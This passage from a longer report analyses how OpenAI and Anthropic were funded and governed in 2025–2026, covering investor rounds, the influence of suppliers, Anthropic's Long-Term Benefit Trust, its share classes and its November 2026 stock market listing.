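OpenAI raised $110 billion from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank in February 2026, and the round had grown to $122 billion by the end of March. Microsoft and about two dozen others also took part. The round valued OpenAI at $852 billion, including the new money. If the full amount bought shares at that price, investors in the round got about 14% of the company, and the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%. The value of that stake still rose from $130 billion to around $190 billion.

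Amazon and Nvidia together supplied $80 billion, about two-thirds of the round, and both sell OpenAI the computing it needs. A supplier can afford to pay more for shares than a purely financial investor. Suppose a chipmaker invests $30 billion and the lab spends all of it on that company's chips, which cost $9 billion to make. If the lab could not have bought the chips without the investment, the chipmaker has in effect paid $9 billion for $30 billion of stock. The price in such a round is therefore a weaker guide to the lab's worth than a price set by investors who have nothing to sell to the lab.

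A supplier can also help finance a lab without buying a stake in it. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI warrants for up to 160 million AMD shares, which OpenAI earns as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. OpenAI can sell the shares to help pay for the chips, while AMD gains a customer whose name raises AMD's share price.

These arrangements expose suppliers to OpenAI as both shareholders and sellers. By July 2026 OpenAI had made more than $665 billion of chip and data center commitments, more than five times what it raised in the March round. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that OpenAI had also developed its own chip with Broadcom. If OpenAI's growth slows, its suppliers lose sales and their shares in it lose value. They therefore have good reasons to want it to keep growing whatever the safety committee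 thinks, though none of them can vote the committee out.

### The autumn round

In September 2026, large investors approached OpenAI about a new private round at a $1.2 trillion valuation. OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion, citing demand for its coding tool Codex and its newest models. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) also reports that the money could let OpenAI delay a listing by one or two quarters. OpenAI then sought $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation.

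Some investors balked at the valuation, and by October 22 OpenAI had lowered it to $1.25 trillion, with investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American firm Coatue leading the round. Here too, OpenAI was negotiating for supplies while raising money, in this case for computing capacity from the Emirates, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026).

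OpenAI asked investors to commit by October 30, and some reduced their share. It cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, with about $11 billion secured, and planned to approach family offices and wealthy individuals for more (*OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026)). The $11 billion arrived on November 6. OpenAI expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, and at that rate the $11 billion would last about three months.

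The round was still open in December. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) says OpenAI lowered its targets because investor interest fell short of expectations. Flat revenue was one likely reason. It was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September and about the same at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's target. AI stocks had also fallen sharply on the day of the October deadline, so investors across the market were more nervous than in September.

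Even the reduced price was almost 50% above the March price, and few companies have raised $11 billion in a private round. But OpenAI's spending plans depend on it continuing to raise far larger sums.

### Whether safety explains the delay

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. On September 11, Altman told *Fortune* that concerns about AI safety made it an "ill-advised moment to go public". Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and said the timing would depend partly on "what the moment is like in society with this technology".

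The timetable had already been slipping for other reasons. In June Bloomberg reported that OpenAI might wait until 2027, and others reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. SoftBank's shares fell by as much as 13% on the news (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). On August 19, three weeks before Altman's interview, the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if growth stayed fast. She called the listing "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from March gave the company flexibility (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). Altman's statement about safety therefore changed little except to rule out a listing before 2027.

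When he made the statement, investors were offering $1.2 trillion, more than the price he had reportedly held out for in June, so the weak demand that reporters later described does not explain it either. The offers made a listing less urgent because OpenAI could raise money without publishing its accounts or answering to public stockholders. Investors started cutting back in October, and by December weak demand had become a much better explanation for why the company was still private and short of its target.

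Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, takes the safety fears seriously but wonders whether it is "easier to talk about apocalyptic fears of the future than concerns of the present". The suspicion seems fair. Altman may well have thought it unwise to sell shares to the public during a scare, but that is a concern about public reaction, and OpenAI named no safety condition it had to meet before listing. It was also willing to raise tens of billions of dollars privately within days. Anthropic, which Coxon had resigned from, went ahead with its own listing in November and found plenty of buyers.

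OpenAI's later preparations for its IPO follow the same pattern. On December 3 Brockman told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", which counts money for more the sooner it arrives. He told them to plan six months ahead instead of two years, and to judge projects by revenue instead of measures such as weekly users. One reason he gave was the coming listing, which would bring "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will still make some long-term bets, such as drug development.

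The states' conditions do not prevent any of this. The Foundation's committee can stop OpenAI from releasing a model it considers dangerous, but which models and products to build is mostly a business decision, in which the directors may consider the stockholders' interests.

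## Anthropic's private investors and its trust, 2021 to mid-2026

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, but the founders chose a different structure for Anthropic, a public benefit corporation that sold shares with no cap on returns. To protect the mission, they designed a trust that would gradually gain the right to choose most of the directors, and they gave their largest investors non-voting shares. By May 2026 investors valued the company at $965 billion, and the trust could elect four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats.

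| Date | Raised | Valuation | Investors included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | $124 million | Not announced | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2022 | $580 million | Not announced | Sam Bankman-Fried and colleagues |
| May 2023 | $450 million | $4.1 billion sought | Google, Salesforce |
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | Iconiq, Qatar's state fund |
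| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | Coatue, Singapore's GIC |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Sequoia |

Most of Amazon's money, and much of Google's, came through separate deals.

### Backers who shared the founders' concerns

Tallinn, who had invested in DeepMind because he worried about AI, led Anthropic's first round. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation, also took part, according to a list of rounds in the comments on Stein-Perlman (2024), *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The founders wrote an early version of the trust into the documents for the round, and these investors agreed to it.

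Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a large donor to AI safety work. FTX supplied about $500 million of the 2022 round. It went bankrupt that November, after Bankman-Fried had spent its customers' deposits, and its administrators took control of its stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic.

FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic stake in 2024 for $884 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. That figure appears to cover only the first sale, of about two-thirds of the shares. The rest sold for roughly $450 million a few months later. The largest buyer in the first sale was a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. FTX's creditors made a good profit, but they would have made far more by waiting. Even if later funding rounds had cut the 8% stake in half, it would have been worth about $39 billion in May 2026.

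FTX's shares carried no votes, so neither the administrators nor the buyers gained any say over Anthropic's board. This was fortunate for the founders, because an investor who cares about the mission can go bankrupt, and its shares then go to whoever pays most for them. Limits written into the shares still apply after the sale, even if the new owner doesn't care about the mission.

### The 2023 pitch

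In the spring of 2023, TechCrunch obtained the presentation Anthropic was showing to investors. The company wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years and planned to build a model ten times more capable than any then available, which would take $1 billion of spending over 18 months (Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI*). Anthropic told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles" (quoted in AIwire, 2023).

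This was hard to reconcile with what Anthropic had been telling people who worried about an AI race. In March 2023 it published an essay saying it generally kept its capabilities work private because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also finished a first version of Claude in 2022 and held it back. Several people who had talked with Amodei in those years later recalled him saying that Anthropic would study the most advanced models but not advance the frontier by releasing them. Anthropic never published a promise in those words.

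The founders probably believed both that racing was dangerous and that they had to be among the winners, and stressed whichever belief suited the audience. The two messages could also be reconciled if Anthropic meant that newcomers would never catch up with a leading group, and that it would stay in that group without getting ahead of OpenAI. That reading is less likely, because "anyone" is a strange word to choose for it and a company that plans to come second is hard to sell to a venture fund.

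Anthropic did later hold back a model that was ahead of its competitors'. In April 2026, while reportedly preparing to list its shares, it announced that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for a general release. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called withholding the model an unusual stance that "could pay off in the long run". Anthropic gave access to a limited group of organizations, including its investors Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, to find and fix security flaws.

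### Amazon and Google

Google paid about $300 million for roughly 10% of Anthropic in early 2023. Amazon followed that September, and by 2025 had invested $8 billion through convertible notes, which have been turning into preferred stock without votes (Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Neither company got a board seat. The terms looked like this by the spring of 2026:

| | Amazon | Google |
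| --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the stake | Notes and nonvoting preferred stock | Nonvoting stock |
| Size | Capped at 12% | About 14%, capped at 15% |
| New money in 2026 | $5 billion, then up to $20 billion | $10 billion, then up to $30 billion |
| What the later money can depend on | Delivery of computing capacity | Anthropic's revenue |
| What it sells Anthropic | Cloud computing and chips | Cloud computing and chips |

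Most of these figures come from *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). The 12% cap and the funding conditions are in contracts that Anthropic published with its prospectus in October 2026. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes those contracts. Nolan had reported estimates that put Amazon's stake in the mid-to-high teens, which were probably too high unless the contract counts shares differently.

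Amodei told TIME in 2024 that Anthropic's deals with Amazon and Google were "worlds apart" from Microsoft's with OpenAI. He had a point, because Microsoft had a veto over major changes at OpenAI, while Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic's board elections. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, said their shares would not count in a vote to change the trust.

Anthropic's investors can also influence it through funding conditions and commercial deals. Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the published contracts. This gives a lab that wants the money a reason to release products sooner, regardless of who elects its directors. OpenAI had the same incentive when it was courting Microsoft in 2022. Anthropic also promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, though it also buys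 from Google and Microsoft, which makes it less dependent on any one of them.

Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $74.2 billion in its April 2026 accounts, more than nine times the $8 billion it had invested. In the first quarter alone, it booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains from Anthropic. Amazon had not sold its stake, so these gains reflected what other investors were willing to pay for Anthropic's shares.

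Competition authorities in Britain and the United States examined Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in September 2024 that Amazon's investment fell outside its merger rules, because Anthropic's British revenue and the companies' combined market share were too small. In November it concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic.

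Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission were more worried. In a January 2025 report on these two partnerships and Microsoft's with OpenAI, they found that the cloud companies had gained some rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on their partners' services. They warned that the partnerships could make it costly for a lab to switch suppliers and could give cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor. They did not find that anyone had broken the law. The US Justice Department, which had won a monopoly case against Google over its search engine, asked a court in 2024 to make Google sell its AI investments, but dropped the request in March 2025.

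### How the trust works

A benefit corporation's stockholders can still replace directors who put the mission first, so Anthropic's founders devised the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In May 2023 the company created a class of stock, Class T, and issued it only to the trust. The stock has almost no financial value, but it lets the trust elect and remove a set number of directors.

The number of directors the trust could elect started at one of five and rose to two and then three. The last step was due in May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised money so fast that the trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024, two and a half years early. This was a clever design because the trust gained power as Anthropic took on more investor money and the pressure that comes with it.

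Five trustees, who may not own Anthropic stock, decide how to use these rights. Anthropic's board picked the original five after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, compares this to how a nonprofit hospital's board chooses its own new members. The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information they reasonably need, but the company may refuse in order to protect customers' secrets or avoid excessive cost.

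Anthropic must also notify the trust before taking certain steps. Under the 2024 charter, it had to give five days' notice before transferring shares that carried half or more of the votes. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, it must also give notice before handing over a sufficiently capable model. The trustees can't veto these steps, so to stop one they have to persuade the directors or replace those the trust elected.

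Stockholders kept a way to change the trust without its consent, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls a "failsafe" for an experiment that might go wrong. Anthropic did not publish the required majorities. Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, got the 2024 charter from the state of Delaware and found them there. Stockholders could either win a separate vote in each of three groups or win one combined vote:

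| Who has to agree | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes: founders' voting common stock | Majority | 75% |
| Separate votes: Series A preferred stock | Majority | 50% |
| Separate votes: other voting preferred stock | Majority | 75% |
| Combined vote: all voting stock except the trust's | 75% | 85% |

The Series A investors, Tallinn's group, had their own vote because they had bought in the first round. The combined vote could bypass theirs, but from November 2025 anyone with more than 15% of the votes could block the combined vote. The charter also required 75% of the board to approve such a change. The board had five seats at the time, so approval required four votes, including those of at least two of the trust's three directors.

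These rules protected the trust's rights in the charter, but a separate trust agreement governed the trust itself. By October 2026, loops had found nothing in the latest charter that let stockholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement.

The law also limits what the trust's directors can do, because they owe stockholders the same duties as the other directors. During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, anxious investors and customers asked Israel whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. TIME concluded that the trust's directors probably could not act as drastically as OpenAI's board had. Anthropic was presenting the same structure to investors as safe for their money and to the public as a check on the company, and it can only be both to a limited extent. Still, any board can dismiss a chief executive,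 and a public benefit corporation's directors would have a better defense than most directors if they did so to protect the public.

### Slow appointments and an unpublished agreement

The trust was slow to use its power. It planned to elect a director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, of the data company Confluent, until May 2024. By then, the trustees Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, had left, and nobody had replaced them. Anthropic said that Matheny had left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work and that the trustees would choose replacements "in due course".

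The trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024 but had no majority in place until Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. The majority lasted five weeks. Kreps resigned on May 22, and the board before the listing looked like this:

| Elected by | Seats | Directors in October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common stockholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
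| Voting preferred stockholders | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

With six directors, the board could split three to three, and the chief executive would break the tie. While the trustees left the seat empty, Amodei and the two other directors stockholders had chosen could therefore outvote the trust's side. Nothing suggests that such a split occurred, but the trust exists to hold a majority and should treat filling its seats as urgent.

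Stein-Perlman made the sharpest criticism of the trust in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). He argued that Anthropic kept citing the trust as evidence of its good intentions while hiding the document that would show whether stockholders could overrule the trust. He added that the threat of being overruled might be enough to keep trustees quiet. He could think of no reason for the secrecy except that the terms were weak. After reading the charter, he softened his criticism somewhat and tentatively called its thresholds "super reasonable", but he still wanted to see the trust agreement.

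Anthropic replied to such doubts in general terms. It had described the trust from the beginning as an experiment that it was "not yet ready to hold ... out as an example", and it argued that a new structure needed a way to be corrected. That is a good reason for an override, but it doesn't explain why the terms were secret. Anthropic still hadn't published the agreement on October 22, 2026, when Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, called the trust opaque. Anthropic filed the agreement publicly four days later, as an exhibit to its prospectus, so it evidently could have done so earlier.

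The trustees' backgrounds have also changed. Newer trustees include Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, whom the trust appointed in July 2026 (Anthropic (2026)). The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, became a trustee in January and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who may soon want a job at the company is less independent than the ban on owning stock suggests. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Unlike Christiano, none of the current trustees made their name in technical research on how AI might escape human control.

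### Money from the Gulf

In 2024 Anthropic reportedly refused, on national security grounds, to let Saudi Arabia buy any of FTX's stake in the company. Amodei had argued publicly that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. In July 2025 *WIRED* published parts of a memo in which he told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar.

Amodei admitted in the memo that taking Gulf money would probably enrich people he called dictators, and he was not happy about it. But he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". He distinguished taking investment, which he would accept, from building large data centers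 in the Gulf, which he thought could give its governments real power over AI.

The distinction is reasonable, since a passive shareholder cannot switch a model off or steal it. But Amodei saw that an investor who may put more money into the next round has some influence even without votes, and he expected that Gulf investors might ask for more than a return. He chose to accept only money that came without conditions. Outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic has kept to this, because it has not published what the investors asked for.

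Qatar's state fund joined the September 2025 round, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined both rounds in 2026. The memo shows how the argument for staying at the frontier can weaken other commitments. Amodei argued that the company could no longer act on his objections to authoritarian money if it was to stay at the frontier, but he did not say the objections had been wrong.

### The promise to pause

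Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of danger that a model might reach and the precautions each level would require. Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its models became more dangerous before it had the precautions ready. This was probably its most important mission commitment, because keeping it could have meant falling behind competitors.

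In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this promise. The new version separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put many of the stricter precautions in the second group. Anthropic also committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety. It would consider delaying development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that there was a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping while competitors carried on would not have helped anyone.

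A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one careful company might let a careless one take the lead. The 2023 policy also assumed that governments and other labs would adopt similar rules, which mostly did not happen. But competitors were just as likely to keep going during a pause in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and took credit for it. A commitment that lapses when competition becomes intense offers little protection, because that is when a lab is most tempted to cut corners.

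No evidence has emerged that investors asked for the change, though Anthropic had closed a $30 billion round less than two weeks earlier. They would have had little need to ask, since a long pause would have been ruinous for a lab that had just raised that much to build larger models. The trust could not have stopped the revision directly. Under the old policy, the trustees received regular reports on Anthropic's compliance, but the board could rewrite the policy after consulting them.

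### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible.

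On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. He added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Anthropic could bear losing its military contract, which was worth less than 2% of its annual revenue. Hegseth's wider threat was much worse, because Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all work for the military. Taken literally, it would have made Anthropic's main investors, which also supplied its chips and servers, choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

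Reuters reported in early March that Amodei had discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that some investors were pressing Anthropic to calm things down. That was a milder request than dropping the two limits. Amodei partly complied. He apologized for the tone of a leaked message to staff about the dispute, and he stressed that the formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement and affected only work on military contracts. But Anthropic kept both limits and sued the government on March 9. Microsoft, an investor and supplier with large military contracts, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

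A federal judge suspended the designation later that month. Axios reported that the dispute was still unresolved in early June. On August 27 a court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

Anthropic appeared to risk more by keeping this commitment than by keeping any of its others. Google, by contrast, had already dropped its own pledge on weapons. But Anthropic's commitment was easier to keep than a pause would have been, because it covered two uses that few customers outside government wanted and let the company keep training its models and selling them to everyone else. Investors had little to fear once the courts intervened and sales kept growing.

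### The $965 billion round

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $47 billion in May. On May 28 it announced that it had raised $65 billion (Anthropic (2026)). Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round, which included $15 billion that cloud companies had already promised. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also invested, so several more of Anthropic's suppliers became shareholders.

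Anthropic said the money would pay for safety research, computing and new products. Its announcement quoted a partner from each of the four lead investors, and none mentioned safety. They talked about demand from businesses and the speed of technical progress. Only Neil Mehta of Greenoaks brought up the mission, praising how it, Anthropic's culture and its "commercial momentum" reinforced each other. Press release statements are weak evidence of what investors think in private, but these suggest that Anthropic no longer needed backers who shared Tallinn's worries.

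If the whole $65 billion bought shares at the announced price, the new investors received about 6.7% of Anthropic, less than the roughly 10% Google had received for $300 million three years earlier.

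## Anthropic's stock market listing

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on November 19. Investors bought a claim on its profits but very little control over the company. The seven founders control a single share that outvotes all the shares the public can buy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. So if the board withholds a profitable model because it thinks the model is dangerous, investors cannot vote the board out. Pressure to release the model could still come from competitors, staff and about $900 billion of commitments, mostly for computing.

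### How Anthropic describes itself to investors

A prospectus is meant partly to attract investors and partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Anthropic had to write one about a technology it considers potentially catastrophic.

Anthropic states its mission on the cover page as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It also says it wants to help humanity safely enter an era when AI has "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" over much of what people do. When Google went public in 2004, its prospectus included the motto "Don't Be Evil," which Ortutay points out was not legally binding. Anthropic's purpose is in its charter, so its directors at least have a legal duty to consider it.

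To investors who care only about money, Anthropic argues that customers choose Claude partly because it is safe, which would make safety spending a kind of product development. Safety can also lose sales, and Anthropic warns that it may forgo some profit when that happens. Benefit-corporation law leaves that choice to the directors, so the warning leaves them free to give up almost any amount of profit without obliging them to give up any.

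Anthropic also warns of catastrophic risks from AI and of political backlash, which it had already faced in its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly. He also thinks it treats alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible, and it plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

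Securities lawyers probably account for some of this understatement. Amodei was much less restrained at the Nasdaq opening ceremony, where he spoke of a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if people neglect safety and if they are "obsessed" with it (NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026)). But the understatement could cause trouble later. If Anthropic had told investors plainly that it would give up large sums to keep a dangerous model off the market, anyone who bought shares anyway would have had little reason to complain when it did. With the vaguer wording, an executive who wants to release such a model can argue that investors never agreed to so large a sacrifice.

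### The $80.7 billion loss

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Most of the loss involved no cash and came from convertible notes that Amazon and others had bought when Anthropic was worth far less. Accounting rules required Anthropic to treat the notes as debt and increase the recorded amount as its shares became more valuable.

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion through a note that will convert into 100 million shares, at $10 each. The share price then rises to $50:

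- The company now owes shares worth $5 billion.
- It books the increase of $4 billion as a loss, although it has paid nothing.
- When the note converts, the debt disappears and the holder gets the 100 million shares.

The notes came at the expense of Anthropic's other shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company because the noteholders got stock at earlier prices. Amazon's notes converted as the company went public, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), so losses of this kind should mostly stop.

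Mowshowitz calls Anthropic profitable and puts its cash flow for the same six months at plus $3.9 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose 45% from the quarter before, and the company had an adjusted operating margin of 11%. (Companies choose what to exclude from adjusted figures, often including the stock they pay to employees.) The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking for patience while it burns billions. These descriptions can both be right, because Anthropic took in more cash than it spent early in 2026, but much larger computing bills are now falling due.

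### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's charter divides economic rights and voting rights among five classes of common stock:

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires one |
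| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four directors, from a single share |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | On certain limited matters |

A supplier can own a large part of Anthropic through Class N shares without gaining votes. If the supplier sells those shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and the buyer can vote.

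The founders had no extra votes before the listing, and Anthropic created Class F shares to help protect them from outside shareholder pressure, according to two people who spoke to the news site The Information (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*).

Class E is separate from the stock that employees receive as pay. It is worth nothing and exists only to let them vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the votes as covering "specified protections". Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Class E therefore appears to give employees a say in whether the trust keeps its power, but no vote on ordinary business.

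### What a public shareholder's vote is worth

Suppose a pension fund buys 10% of all the Class A shares, which would cost many tens of billions of dollars:

- On most matters it has 10% × 49.9% = 4.99% of the vote.
- If every other Class A holder sided with it, they would have 49.9% and lose to the founders' 50.1%.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that buyers of Class A shares will usually have no influence on the result of a stockholder vote. Founders normally lose voting power each time their company issues stock to raise money, but Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the vote however many new shares are sold.

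All seven founders are members of the company that holds the Class F share, and a majority of them must agree on how to use this power. If they cannot, Anthropic divides the share's votes in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The pension fund's 10% of Class A would then decide 10% of the whole vote (4.99% from its own shares plus 10% of the Class F share's 50.1%), as it would in a company with one vote per share.

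The Class F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, when founders leave, control passes to those who remain. Four founders can decide the vote while all seven remain, but two could decide it if only three were left.

Nasdaq classes Anthropic as a "controlled company", meaning that one person or group has more than half the votes for directors. The exchange exempts such companies from some of its rules, including the requirement that most directors be independent.

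### The directors and the trust

The general vote elects three of the seven directors, so the founders can choose all three. The trust elects the other four, but Zinner notes that one of those choices needs additional approval. The trust therefore has full control of only three seats, the same number as the founders.

The trustees choose their own successors and can renew their one-year terms indefinitely. When Anthropic went public, one of the five trustee positions was empty.

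According to Bilanz, the trust can stop company decisions, but only through the directors it elects. Anthropic states in the prospectus that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace their directors, which is a slow way to influence the release of a particular model.

The listing seems to have changed who can overrule the trust. Before the listing, large majorities of the voting stockholders could change the trust's powers, so investors had to take part. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement among several parties. If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can make such a change together, most of the outside investors' part in overruling the trust has passed to the people who work at Anthropic.

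This protects the trust from a hostile shareholder, but much less from an alliance of staff and chief executive like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's staff and founders could use their votes to take away the trust's power if it dismissed a popular chief executive. The employees could also refuse to help the founders, so the trust would be much safer if they shared its concerns.

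The trust's powers have no end date, so they would outlast the founders' share. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### The sale and its buyers

Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share on November 18. The widely reported total of $81.3 billion covers only the 980 million shares in the basic offering. The banks running the sale had an option to buy 147 million more at the same price, and they used all of it. Anthropic also sold Class N shares privately to seven companies. When the sales closed, Anthropic (2026) published the final numbers:

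| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic public offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion |
| Private sale | 313 million | $26.0 billion |
| Total | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

About $2 billion of this went to existing stockholders who sold some of their shares. After fees, Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion. At $83 a share the company was worth around $1.5 trillion, so the public offering covered only about 6% of it.

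Anthropic's shares closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading. On the second day they fell back close to $83 before closing at $88.91, about 8% below the first day's close. Two days of trading are too few to show whether investors mind having so little power, but they did buy every share on offer, at a price that valued Anthropic at 50% more than in May.

The seven private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Anthropic was already getting chips or computing from all of these except Micron, which makes memory for the industry, and TSMC, which makes chips for other companies. Some of that supply comes through partners. Google paid about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, which leaves $12.5 billion for the other four.

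Almost half of the private money, $12.5 billion, was cash that Google and AMD had already promised conditionally. Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion under certain conditions, and its $10 billion purchase cut the remaining commitment to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed its chips, and its $2.5 billion purchase counts toward that sum.

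The exchange also made Anthropic a little more independent. Google could have tied its later payments to revenue targets, but Anthropic now has $10 billion of that money regardless of its sales.

Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, has offered to lend it money for some of the payments, and now owns stock in it. Broadcom has no votes, but if Anthropic misses a payment, it has to deal with Broadcom. Zinner points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but adds that this doesn't show any supplier has used those rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

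After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares. Amazon's stake is above the 12% cap in its investment contract, so the cap must count shares differently or no longer apply. Together the two companies own more than a quarter of Anthropic but have no say in electing its directors. If they sell, their shares will generally turn into Class A, and the new owners will share the 49.9% of the votes with everyone else. Those votes would become important if the founders' share had disappeared by then.

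### The Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledges

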